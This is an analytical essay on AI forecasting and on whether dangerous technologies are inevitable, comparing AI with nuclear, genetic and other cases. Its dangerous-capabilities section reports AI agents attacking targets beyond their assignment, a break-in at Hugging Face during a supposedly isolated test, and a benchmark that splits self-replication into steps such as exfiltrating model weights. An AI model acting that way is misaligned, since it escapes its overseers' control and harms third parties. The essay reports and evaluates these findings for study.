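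Lighthill thought researchers had underestimated the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger. Suppose a program is looking for a sequence of moves and has ten options at each step. There are ten billion possible ten-step sequences, and a computer that checks a billion a second would get through them in ten seconds. Checking every twenty-step sequence would take it about 3,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. Programs avoided this growth only when programmers put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem, and that method could not lead to general intelligence.

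John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. The complaint was fair, but Lighthill was right about the methods of the time. His report made British academics and funders lose confidence in the field for almost a decade. The US government had already stopped funding machine translation after a critical review in 1966, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reduced its support for AI in the 1970s. Historians disagree about how bad this first "AI winter" was. Muehlhauser quotes one, Nils Nilsson, who calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". A lack of money therefore can't explain the whole delay.

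Money came back in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with rival programmes, as the genie argument predicts. War on the Rocks reports that DARPA spent more than $1 billion on its programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, between 1983 and 1993. The planned products included an assistant for fighter pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*.

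War on the Rocks describes the programme's "eventual collapse". Roland and Shiman (2002) found in *Strategic Computing* that its veterans disagreed even about its goals, though most thought it had made a historic contribution to computing. The programme produced nothing close to general intelligence. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover, and investors lost interest towards the end of the decade. Rivalry had persuaded governments to fund an attempt, but researchers still did not know which method would work.

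Neural networks, the method that eventually worked, were one of the topics in the Dartmouth proposal. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections, so nobody has to write out the rules. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple networks could not do certain things, and research funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. The hardware was also far too weak. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, noted in 1963 that simulated networks had at most a few thousand units, while he put the brain at ten billion neurons (the real figure is about 86 billion). He added that even with ten billion units, nobody would know how to connect them.

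Shannon had also suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. This is a fairly good description of a modern neural network. Researchers still had to find a practical way to train networks with several layers, a method that became widely known in 1986. They also needed huge numbers of examples, which the internet later supplied, and chips that could do many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers developed such chips for video-game graphics. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto trained a network on two of these chips and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Fisher and Severini write that work by Hinton's teams led to the AI boom of the 2010s.

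The Dartmouth proposal's remark about hardware looks wrong in hindsight, though it was reasonable for the kind of program most of the proposers had in mind. Faster computers do little for a program that searches blindly, but they let a program that learns use a larger network and more examples. This history also fits Bostrom's claim that general progress makes neglected capabilities easier to develop, since the companies that made the decisive chips were selling hardware for video games.

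In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. New ideas did have to come first, but AI companies now spend far more each year than 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. McCarthy's range was too wide to be useful for planning, but it was an honest estimate, because it is hard to predict how long a new idea will take.

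### Armstrong and Sotala's count

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to measure these forecasts as a group. It used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. The most common answer was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

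A date about twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster, because it is soon enough to matter but late enough that most forecasters' careers will be over before they can be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

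Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Good and Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. This difference is hardly surprising, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

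Other researchers have found more problems with the collection. AI Impacts (2015) cleaned it up and found that people who volunteered a date in public tended to give one about a decade earlier than similar people who were surveyed. The six earliest predictions all gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. Muehlhauser notes that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

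Even after these corrections, the forecasts disagree so much that most of them must be wrong, and the pioneers were too optimistic. The study does not show that AI is always twenty years away. A forecast can fail only after its date has passed, so by 2012 only old or very short-range ones could have failed. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the median predicted date is in the 2030s. Most of the forecasts that sceptics once mocked have therefore not reached their dates, and some may turn out to be roughly right.

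Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a lot of hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People are fairly good at estimating how long grind will take, but have little basis for predicting when an insight will come. The distinction explains much of the record. Until about 2012, progress in AI depended on new insights and on hardware that nobody was building for AI. Since then, much of the improvement has come from training similar kinds of network with more computing power and data, and trends are now a better guide than they were in 1960.

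### Faster than forecast

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares when AI first did particular tasks with when AI researchers had forecast it would. AI could write simple algorithms in Python by 2021, five years earlier than forecast, and gave better answers than an expert to open-ended factual questions by 2022, four years earlier than forecast. The researchers had also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, but it could not. Progress was faster than forecast in language and code, and slower in physical work. Simon's expectation that people would keep their advantage in rough physical surroundings has held up much better than his dates.

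METR, which tests AI systems, has the most useful long series of measurements. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails at it more than half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this limit at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. For models released in 2025, it put the limit at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is about a ninetyfold increase in under three years. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the recent figures by up to 20%, but the increase would still be more than seventyfold.

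In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The figures are also a weaker guide to ordinary work than they seem, because an assistant that fails half the time needs close supervision, and most jobs are harder to hand over than tasks with clear instructions and an agreed way of scoring the result.

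Scores in mathematics have risen even more steeply. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in its problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. Removing faulty problems might raise a score somewhat, but it could not plausibly explain so large a rise.

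### Which dangerous capabilities exist

Whether "dangerous AI" has arrived depends on which danger is meant, and the evidence is strongest for attacks on computer networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. Such attacks reach their victims through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives a rate of 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

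OpenAI's agents had already attacked a real network, so the evidence was not limited to simulations, where success might not carry over to real networks. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test in July. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, by its own assessment, Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber capability. OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

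The evidence on self-replication comes from tests of separate skills. The Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divided the job into getting money and computers, stealing a model's own files, starting a copy elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Given ten tries at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but it struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Copying a file is much easier than paying for computers to run it while the computers' owners try to shut it down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's scale, so newer models would probably do better. Still, no published test seems to show a model completing every step on the open internet without help.

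The most direct evidence on biological weapons is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference of one person. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a moderate one.

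The trial also used models that are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Both findings could be right, because a skilled team can check and use advice that a beginner might not understand.

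Good's "explosion" would need self-improvement that sustains itself, which nobody has shown. AI companies do use their models to build better ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the intern's successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected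 both results.

Whether faster research starts an explosion depends, as with neutrons in uranium, on how much each round of progress adds to the next. Suppose every improvement in AI makes possible another half as large. The total gain is then 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds twice the first improvement. If every improvement instead leads to a slightly larger one, the gains keep growing until something else limits them, such as the supply of chips. The companies' figures show that AI contributes more to research than it did a year ago, but they are not enough to determine which case applies.

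### Whether any system is AGI

People also disagree about whether AGI, in the sense of AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has arrived. Much of the recent argument concerns Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that humans can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its context, the information it has to work with. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

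Both scores are genuine, and which one matters depends on whether those features count as part of the system. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the field, disputes that Astra is AGI. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, goes further, saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

No system meets Simon's standard of doing any work that a man can do, because robots still can't do many ordinary manual jobs. If the standard covers only intellectual work, the claim is at least arguable for short, well-defined problems, but much weaker for research projects in which somebody has to decide what is worth doing. The dispute matters for scoring old forecasts but less for safety, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to meet any definition of AGI to do so.

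## What separates the technologies that arrived from those that did not

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI, and they have done no better with other ambitious or dangerous technologies. The table compares ten of these technologies. AI does not fit in a single row because some of its dangerous capabilities exist and others do not.

| Technology | Years from idea to first instance | Known route? | Useful products on the way | Able actors | Cost | Substitute | Easy to hide? | Law or norm against it | Outcome |
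|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 12 (from 1933) | Yes, by 1941 | Few | One in wartime | $1.8 billion | None as powerful | Yes, in wartime | None | Built in 1945 |
| Gene-edited baby | 6 (from 2012) | Yes | Many | Many | Roughly that of IVF | Sperm washing, embryo testing | Yes | Broad norm, some laws | Born in 2018 |
| Nuclear-powered missile | 68 (from 1957) | Yes | None | Two | Affordable for a superpower | Ballistic missiles | No | None | Dropped in 1964, probably flew in 2025 |
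| Nuclear-powered bomber | 80 so far (from 1946) | Partly | None | Two at most | About $1 billion spent by 1961, without a flight | Ballistic missiles, refuelling | No | None | Dropped in 1961 |
| Fusion electricity | Over 70 so far | Partly | Few | None yet | Over $15 billion in 1978 dollars | Coal, gas, fission | No | None | Not delivered |
| Hurricane control | 79 so far (from 1947) | No | Doubtful rainmaking | None | Low for experiments | Storm warnings | Not for long | Ban on hostile use only | Given up in 1983 |
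| Solar geoengineering | 52 so far (from 1974) | Mostly | None | Two to ten | $1–10 billion a year | Cutting emissions | No | Norm among scientists, few laws | Not deployed |
| Molecular assembler | 40 so far (from 1986) | No | None | None | Unknown | Ordinary chemistry and chips | Unknown | None | Not built |
| Mirror bacterium | Not yet, no clear start | Partly | Drugs from mirror molecules | None yet | Large | Ordinary chemistry | Not at present | Strong norm since 2024 | Not built |
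| Cloned person | 29 so far (from 1997) | Partly, from monkeys | Cloned animals | Very few | Perhaps dozens of surrogates | IVF, donors | No | Bans in about 46 countries | No confirmed case |

The column of years is the least reliable, because it depends on the starting point chosen for each idea. The atomic bomb took 31 years from Wells's novel, 12 from Szilard's idea of a chain reaction and less than seven from the discovery of fission. The six years for gene-edited babies run from the invention of CRISPR, though people had imagined designing their children long before. Historians tend to date a successful technology from the insight that made it work. Because a failed technology has no such insight, they date it from the first proposal, which makes failures look slower.

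All three technologies that arrived had a known route by the time somebody made a full attempt. This is almost true by definition, and a known route is not enough, because engineers also know roughly how to cool the planet. Technologies with good substitutes also tended not to arrive. Ballistic missiles removed the need for a nuclear-powered missile for decades, IVF left few people with a reason to clone themselves, and coal and gas made fusion less urgent. In the case of the gene-edited babies, sperm washing would have protected the twins from their father's HIV, but it would not have met He Jiankui's goal of being the first person to edit a baby.

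Cost and prohibition are less closely related to whether a technology arrived. The atomic bomb was very expensive and came quickly, while solar geoengineering would be cheap for a large country and nobody has tried it. Gene-edited babies arrived despite broad opposition, while fusion power, assemblers and the nuclear bomber have not arrived, although nobody had forbidden them. Concealment mattered to He Jiankui because other people might have stopped him, but it mattered less to Russia, which kept testing its missile although other governments could detect the tests. Useful products along the way seem to matter most when private investors are paying, since the American government paid for the atomic bomb without needing any.

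The most important factor may be how badly somebody with the means wanted the finished technology, and no column measures that. It is also hard to judge fairly afterwards, because a government that gave up will look as though it never wanted the technology much.

Ten cases are too few to settle any of this. Even in a random sample, three arrivals out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. These ten are not a random sample, because they are famous. The table also has seven factors between the years and the outcome. If each were either present or absent, they could combine in 128 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of those.

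### Inventions made more than once

A much longer list of cases seems to favour inevitability. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), which draws on the writer Brian Potter. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) says they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway, and suggested that the electric railway was inevitable "given the railroad and electric motors".

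The argument depends on conditions that the sociologist Robert Merton made explicit in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He suggested that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention. Fission fits this very well, since physicists in three cities thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of its discovery. But the theory doesn't cover whether the necessary knowledge will ever accumulate. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction years before anyone found an atom that would sustain one.

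The list also contains only things that somebody invented. A machine that six engineers tried and failed to build would not be among the 148. The list is good evidence that one inventor's refusal often makes little difference, but we can't use it to estimate what share of imagined machines get built.

Ogburn and Thomas's list also cannot show how common simultaneous invention is, because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that compared simultaneous discoveries with a total. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% reported that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology found more than one team working independently on 2.9% of proteins. The rate for patents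 was far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02%.

Clancy uses the academic figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54% to 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). Most ordinary discoveries may therefore have no second discoverer for a generation. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked everyone in America who might have helped with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Around the end of the Cold War, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

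Important ideas are less likely to be missed, because more people look for them. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, it has only a 12% chance of staying undiscovered for twenty years. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

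This supports the genie argument more than the low average rates suggest. People argue about dangerous technologies because they can see in advance that these would matter, so several groups are likely to look for a method. If one exists and is cheap enough, a single scientist's silence will probably not protect the world for long. But the rates all come from ideas that somebody did work out, so they can't be applied to a machine that may have no workable design.

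### A hundred predictions from 1967

To find out how often imagined technologies arrive, researchers need a list written in advance. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published one in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Their list named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century.

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports how a panel judged the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the eight panellists scored each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (they wondered what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

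The successes were concentrated in computers and communication. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in that field correct, but no more than half in any of the eight other fields, which included health, aerospace, defence and materials. Computing raises the overall figure, so the average for the other fields must be below 45%. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation, inexpensive ballistic missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

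Albright recommends that forecasters look for long-running trends in the underlying technology. Better components make new applications possible, and falling costs let more people experiment, which keeps the trend going. Computing had such a trend because chips kept getting cheaper and more capable. The economist John Kay, in an essay on the same forecasts, suggests that people exaggerate how fast the rest of the world changes because electronics has changed so fast. Kay also notes that some of the predicted technologies, such as automated grocery shops, were feasible but failed because people did not want them.

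Kahn and Wiener were probably very overconfident. They wrote that, for each of their 100 items, a responsible expert would argue that success was highly likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser reads this as odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The 100 items were supposed to be more likely than those 25, so each should have had a chance above 83%.

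He also gives reasons for caution. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is nothing to compare the 45% with. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were so vague that the panellists disagreed about whether they had happened. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict anything in particular, though their book reads as if they were.

The 45% is therefore a rough base rate for technologies that two well-informed people already considered very likely. A list of everything that people could imagine in 1967 would surely have had a lower rate. But the deadline was only 33 years away, so an innovation that arrived in 2010 would count as a miss. The result does not weaken the genie argument in its undated form, but using the argument to predict a technology within a few decades is harder to justify, because more than half of these informed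 forecasts were wrong.

The scores also don't show why a forecast failed. Human hibernation was presumably too difficult. The reason is less clear for nuclear excavation, because nuclear explosives existed and could move earth. AI Impacts lists their use in construction as a possible case of people resisting a tempting technology, but has not investigated it.

### Technologies that people turned down

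Matthijs Maas, who researched AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compiled the largest collection of possible refusals. He described it as a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which needed much more analysis. His essay in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) lists some of them, including radiological "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, a proposed Soviet computer network called OGAS, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

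Some of the examples are delays that nobody chose. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before anyone thought of the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This shows that mere belief in a law can delay a technology, though the investors were not trying to protect anyone.

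In other cases Maas may have given the wrong reason. He attributes the American decision not to pursue nuclear ramjet missiles to concerns about risk and to treaty commitments, but Hecla and Kemp found that Congress saw no clear military purpose for them. He also writes that treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the rainmaking flights over Vietnam stopped in 1972, four years before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty. These possible mistakes don't invalidate the catalogue, but they show how much the number of genuine cases depends on research that nobody has yet done for most of the list.

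Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time expected, and better than rational self-interest would predict. This is hard to establish from a list of refusals alone, because the list doesn't show how many serious temptations people faced. Refusing 160 out of 200 would be remarkable, but 160 out of 10,000 would be a very small share. Ogburn and Thomas's list has the same weakness, since it contains no failures, so comparing its 148 inventions with the 160 refusals doesn't give a base rate.

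AI Impacts has studied far fewer cases in more depth. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations, covering solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

Many countries have blocked or restricted nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. According to AI Impacts, safety regulation in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. AI Impacts also estimates that such decisions have cost some countries billions of dollars a year, sometimes tens of billions, and led to thousands of deaths, mostly from air pollution caused by other sources of power.

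Restrictions on use also slowed nuclear power's development. Until about 1970, the cost of building nuclear capacity fell by a roughly constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. If that fraction were 20%, five more doublings would cut the cost by about two-thirds. Because of regulation and public opposition, companies built fewer plants, learned less from them and could not lower the price, which made new plants harder to justify.

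In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner. It estimates the possible gain at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives, though the estimate depends on how quickly factories could have made the doses. Nobody ran a covid challenge trial until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials. AI Impacts attributes this to ethical norms and to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people. Boards get hardly any blame for refusing a trial that would have saved lives, but they do get blamed for approving one that goes badly.

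AI Impacts concludes that strong social norms, especially when backed by enforceable rules, can hold back a technology worth enormous sums, and that scientists have unusual influence early in a technology's development. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but companies had less to gain than those sums suggest. Pfizer and Moderna would not have earned much more by selling vaccines two months earlier, and no electricity company gets paid for the lives that cleaner air saves.

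A bigger problem with using these studies against the genie argument is that both technologies exist. Dozens of countries have run nuclear reactors, and researchers carried out at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. *The future of AI is already written*, by the AI company Mechanize, raises American nuclear power as an apparent objection to its own view that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses. The objection is not very strong, because Americans built reactors before they lost interest, and France went on building them. Norms kept nuclear power out of particular countries, but that would not be enough for a technology if a single instance anywhere could cause a disaster.

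### Why the record looks more one-sided than it was

A selection effect makes technological development look more inevitable than it is. Successful technologies leave behind factories, patents and museums, while an idea that nobody built may leave only a memo. Maas points out that people readily remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms treaties, but proposed weapons that never appeared are little known.

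Forgetting unbuilt technologies could greatly inflate the share that seem to get built. Suppose people had seriously imagined 1,000 dangerous technologies and built 200 of them. If historians remembered 90% of the built ones but only 10% of the rest, they would remember 180 that were built and 80 that were not. About 69% of the technologies they remembered would have been built, although the true share was 20%. Nobody knows the real rates of forgetting, so this example only illustrates how the distortion works.

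Even working technologies can disappear from the record. *Technically Lost*, from the newsletter criticalmaas, describes a sophisticated printing industry in the medieval Middle East that cast its plates in tin between the ninth and fourteenth centuries. People forgot it so completely that historians rediscovered it only recently. If an industry that lasted for centuries can be forgotten, an unbuilt design in a notebook has little chance of surviving.

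Scholars may add to the problem through what they choose to study. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of research on how technologies end, describes an "innovation bias" in modern societies, which see technologies as a vehicle of progress, and calls for more attention to their decline. But a researcher who wants examples of restraint will look for cancelled projects and may pass over the many that went ahead without controversy. Famous disappointments such as the flying car are also easier to remember than the thousands of modest inventions that worked. Kahn and Wiener's list is valuable because they wrote it before anyone knew which technologies would arrive, so their choice of items could not favor known successes or known failures.

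### Resisted or merely unattractive

Many of the technologies on a list like Maas's may have failed because they weren't very good. Maas wrote that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s but declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Commenting on the essay on the EA Forum, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel thought it much more likely that batteries could not compete. The energy that batteries store for their size or weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and he doubted that ideas about masculinity could have had nearly as large an effect.

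He is probably right about the main cause. Electric cars returned once batteries improved, as his explanation predicts, although subsidies and pollution rules also helped. The two explanations overlap, because short range was one reason electric cars were unsuitable for touring and had the image they did. Whichever explanation is right, the example provides little evidence about restraint, because companies built and sold electric cars, and buyers who preferred petrol gave up nothing they wanted.

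The general objection is more serious than the example. If most abandoned technologies were too costly, too difficult or worse than the alternatives, they do little to weaken the genie argument, which is about technologies that somebody has a reason to build.

Maas replies in his essay that when a state turns down a promising weapon because of its risks, its cost or moral concerns, later observers often assume that the weapon could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. He accepts that officials sometimes did think a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, but he finds other cases where the cause was political infighting, diplomacy or a sincere worry about harm.

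A technology's absence is not evidence that it was impossible. The government cancelled Project Pluto just after its engine ran successfully, but someone who knew only that the missile never flew might easily assume the engine had not worked. Abandoning a feasible technology is not always restraint, however, since nobody needed Pluto. Officials can also abandon a workable technology because they wrongly think it will fail, in which case they are not knowingly giving anything up.

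Documents from the time could often settle why a technology was not built. The most useful would be a technical assessment from before the decision, because engineers who describe a cancelled project afterwards already know how it ended. If engineers judged beforehand that the technology would probably work at an affordable price, infeasibility is a poor explanation. Historians would then also need evidence that somebody with influence wanted it, such as a request from the armed forces or an offer from a customer. Sweden's nuclear programme passes both tests, since its engineers had made considerable progress and its commander-in-chief had publicly asked for the bomb. Germany's bomb project, which the army reviewed in 1942, passes only the first, because the experts considered a bomb feasible but the officials expected to win the war without one.

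Historians can use budgets to check the reasons officials give. If a government says it cannot afford a weapon but spends more on a less useful one, cost was probably not the real reason. The order of events can also rule out explanations, such as when a programme ends years before the treaty that supposedly ended it. Private letters and minutes are usually better evidence than speeches, because a politician may claim a moral motive for dropping a project that had already failed, or blame technical problems for dropping one that frightened voters.

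What people do when circumstances change is perhaps the best evidence of why they held back. If a government restarts a project as soon as the technology gets cheaper or a substitute stops working, it was probably waiting rather than refusing. Russia returned to nuclear-powered missiles after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, which suggests that principle had little to do with its earlier lack of interest. The evidence of restraint is much stronger when a government keeps refusing a weapon after the technical problems are solved, even though its own generals ask for it.

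These tests work best for large state programmes, which produce audits, minutes and budgets, though many weapons files are still secret. They do not work for a scientist who sees how to make something terrible and decides to tell nobody. This may have happened more often than anyone knows, since it would leave no record in the archives.

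## Whether the pressure to build dangerous AI can be resisted

People building advanced AI have explained publicly why they think it will come. In 2019 Sam Altman told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", according to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare*. He was paraphrasing Oppenheimer, who had described how scientists behave once they find an attractive method. Altman's version makes a much stronger claim, because it gives possibility as the only cause and leaves out the scientists who do the work and the people who fund it.

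His company, OpenAI, later gave better reasons. *Governance of superintelligence* argues that stopping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be difficult and risky. It says the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying. Stopping them all would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail. By November 2025 OpenAI was at least willing to discuss delay, as Rediff (2025) reported that it wanted safety research to inform global decisions such as whether to slow development while people study systems that can improve themselves.

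### The case for inevitability

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, published the most thorough defence of technological inevitability in October 2025. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even when people put barriers in its way.

They argue first that people discover technologies rather than choose them. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions and the Aztecs, who developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years but, like the Spanish, had irrigated farms, cities built on grids, currency and tax officials. They also give the recent example of GPT-4, estimating that the computing power to train such a model became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

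Mechanize's second claim is that nobody can hold back a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. It says nuclear power was easy to restrict because people could burn coal and gas instead, but countries built nuclear weapons because those had no substitute. Governments also failed to contain strong encryption. The United States classed it as a munition in the 1990s but gave up trying to control it within five years. Mechanize accepts that human cloning looks like an exception, but argues that it would take decades to bring benefits and that one generation is too short a test.

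The third claim is that machines that replace workers will beat tools that assist them. Someone still has to operate a better vacuum cleaner, whereas robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Countries that refused such machines would fall behind, as in Dafoe's account of selection by competition.

The second claim fits the historical comparison best, since technologies with good substitutes tended not to get built. But the history of nuclear weapons supports it only in part. It suggests that somebody will build a weapon of unique power, but West Germany and Japan became two of the richest countries in the world without one while under American protection, so an alliance can sometimes substitute for such a weapon.

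### Whether people can choose what they invent

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answers the essay claim by claim and compares Mechanize's view to the doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used carts. He argues that a lack of draught animals doesn't fully explain this, because people could have pushed the carts. Greek craftsmen built a complex astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparable until at least the fourteenth century AD.

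These are good objections to the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order, but they are less reassuring about AI. A society may fail to see a use for the wheel, but dozens of companies already know that a more capable model would be valuable. The Aztecs' isolation also ended in 1519, when the Spanish arrived with ships and guns.

Drago's more serious objection is that Mechanize has made its view impossible to refute. If every technology that people decline to build is then judged not important enough, no refusal can count against the theory. Mechanize could answer this by naming the decisive technologies in advance, and it has named AI, but it has not given a date.

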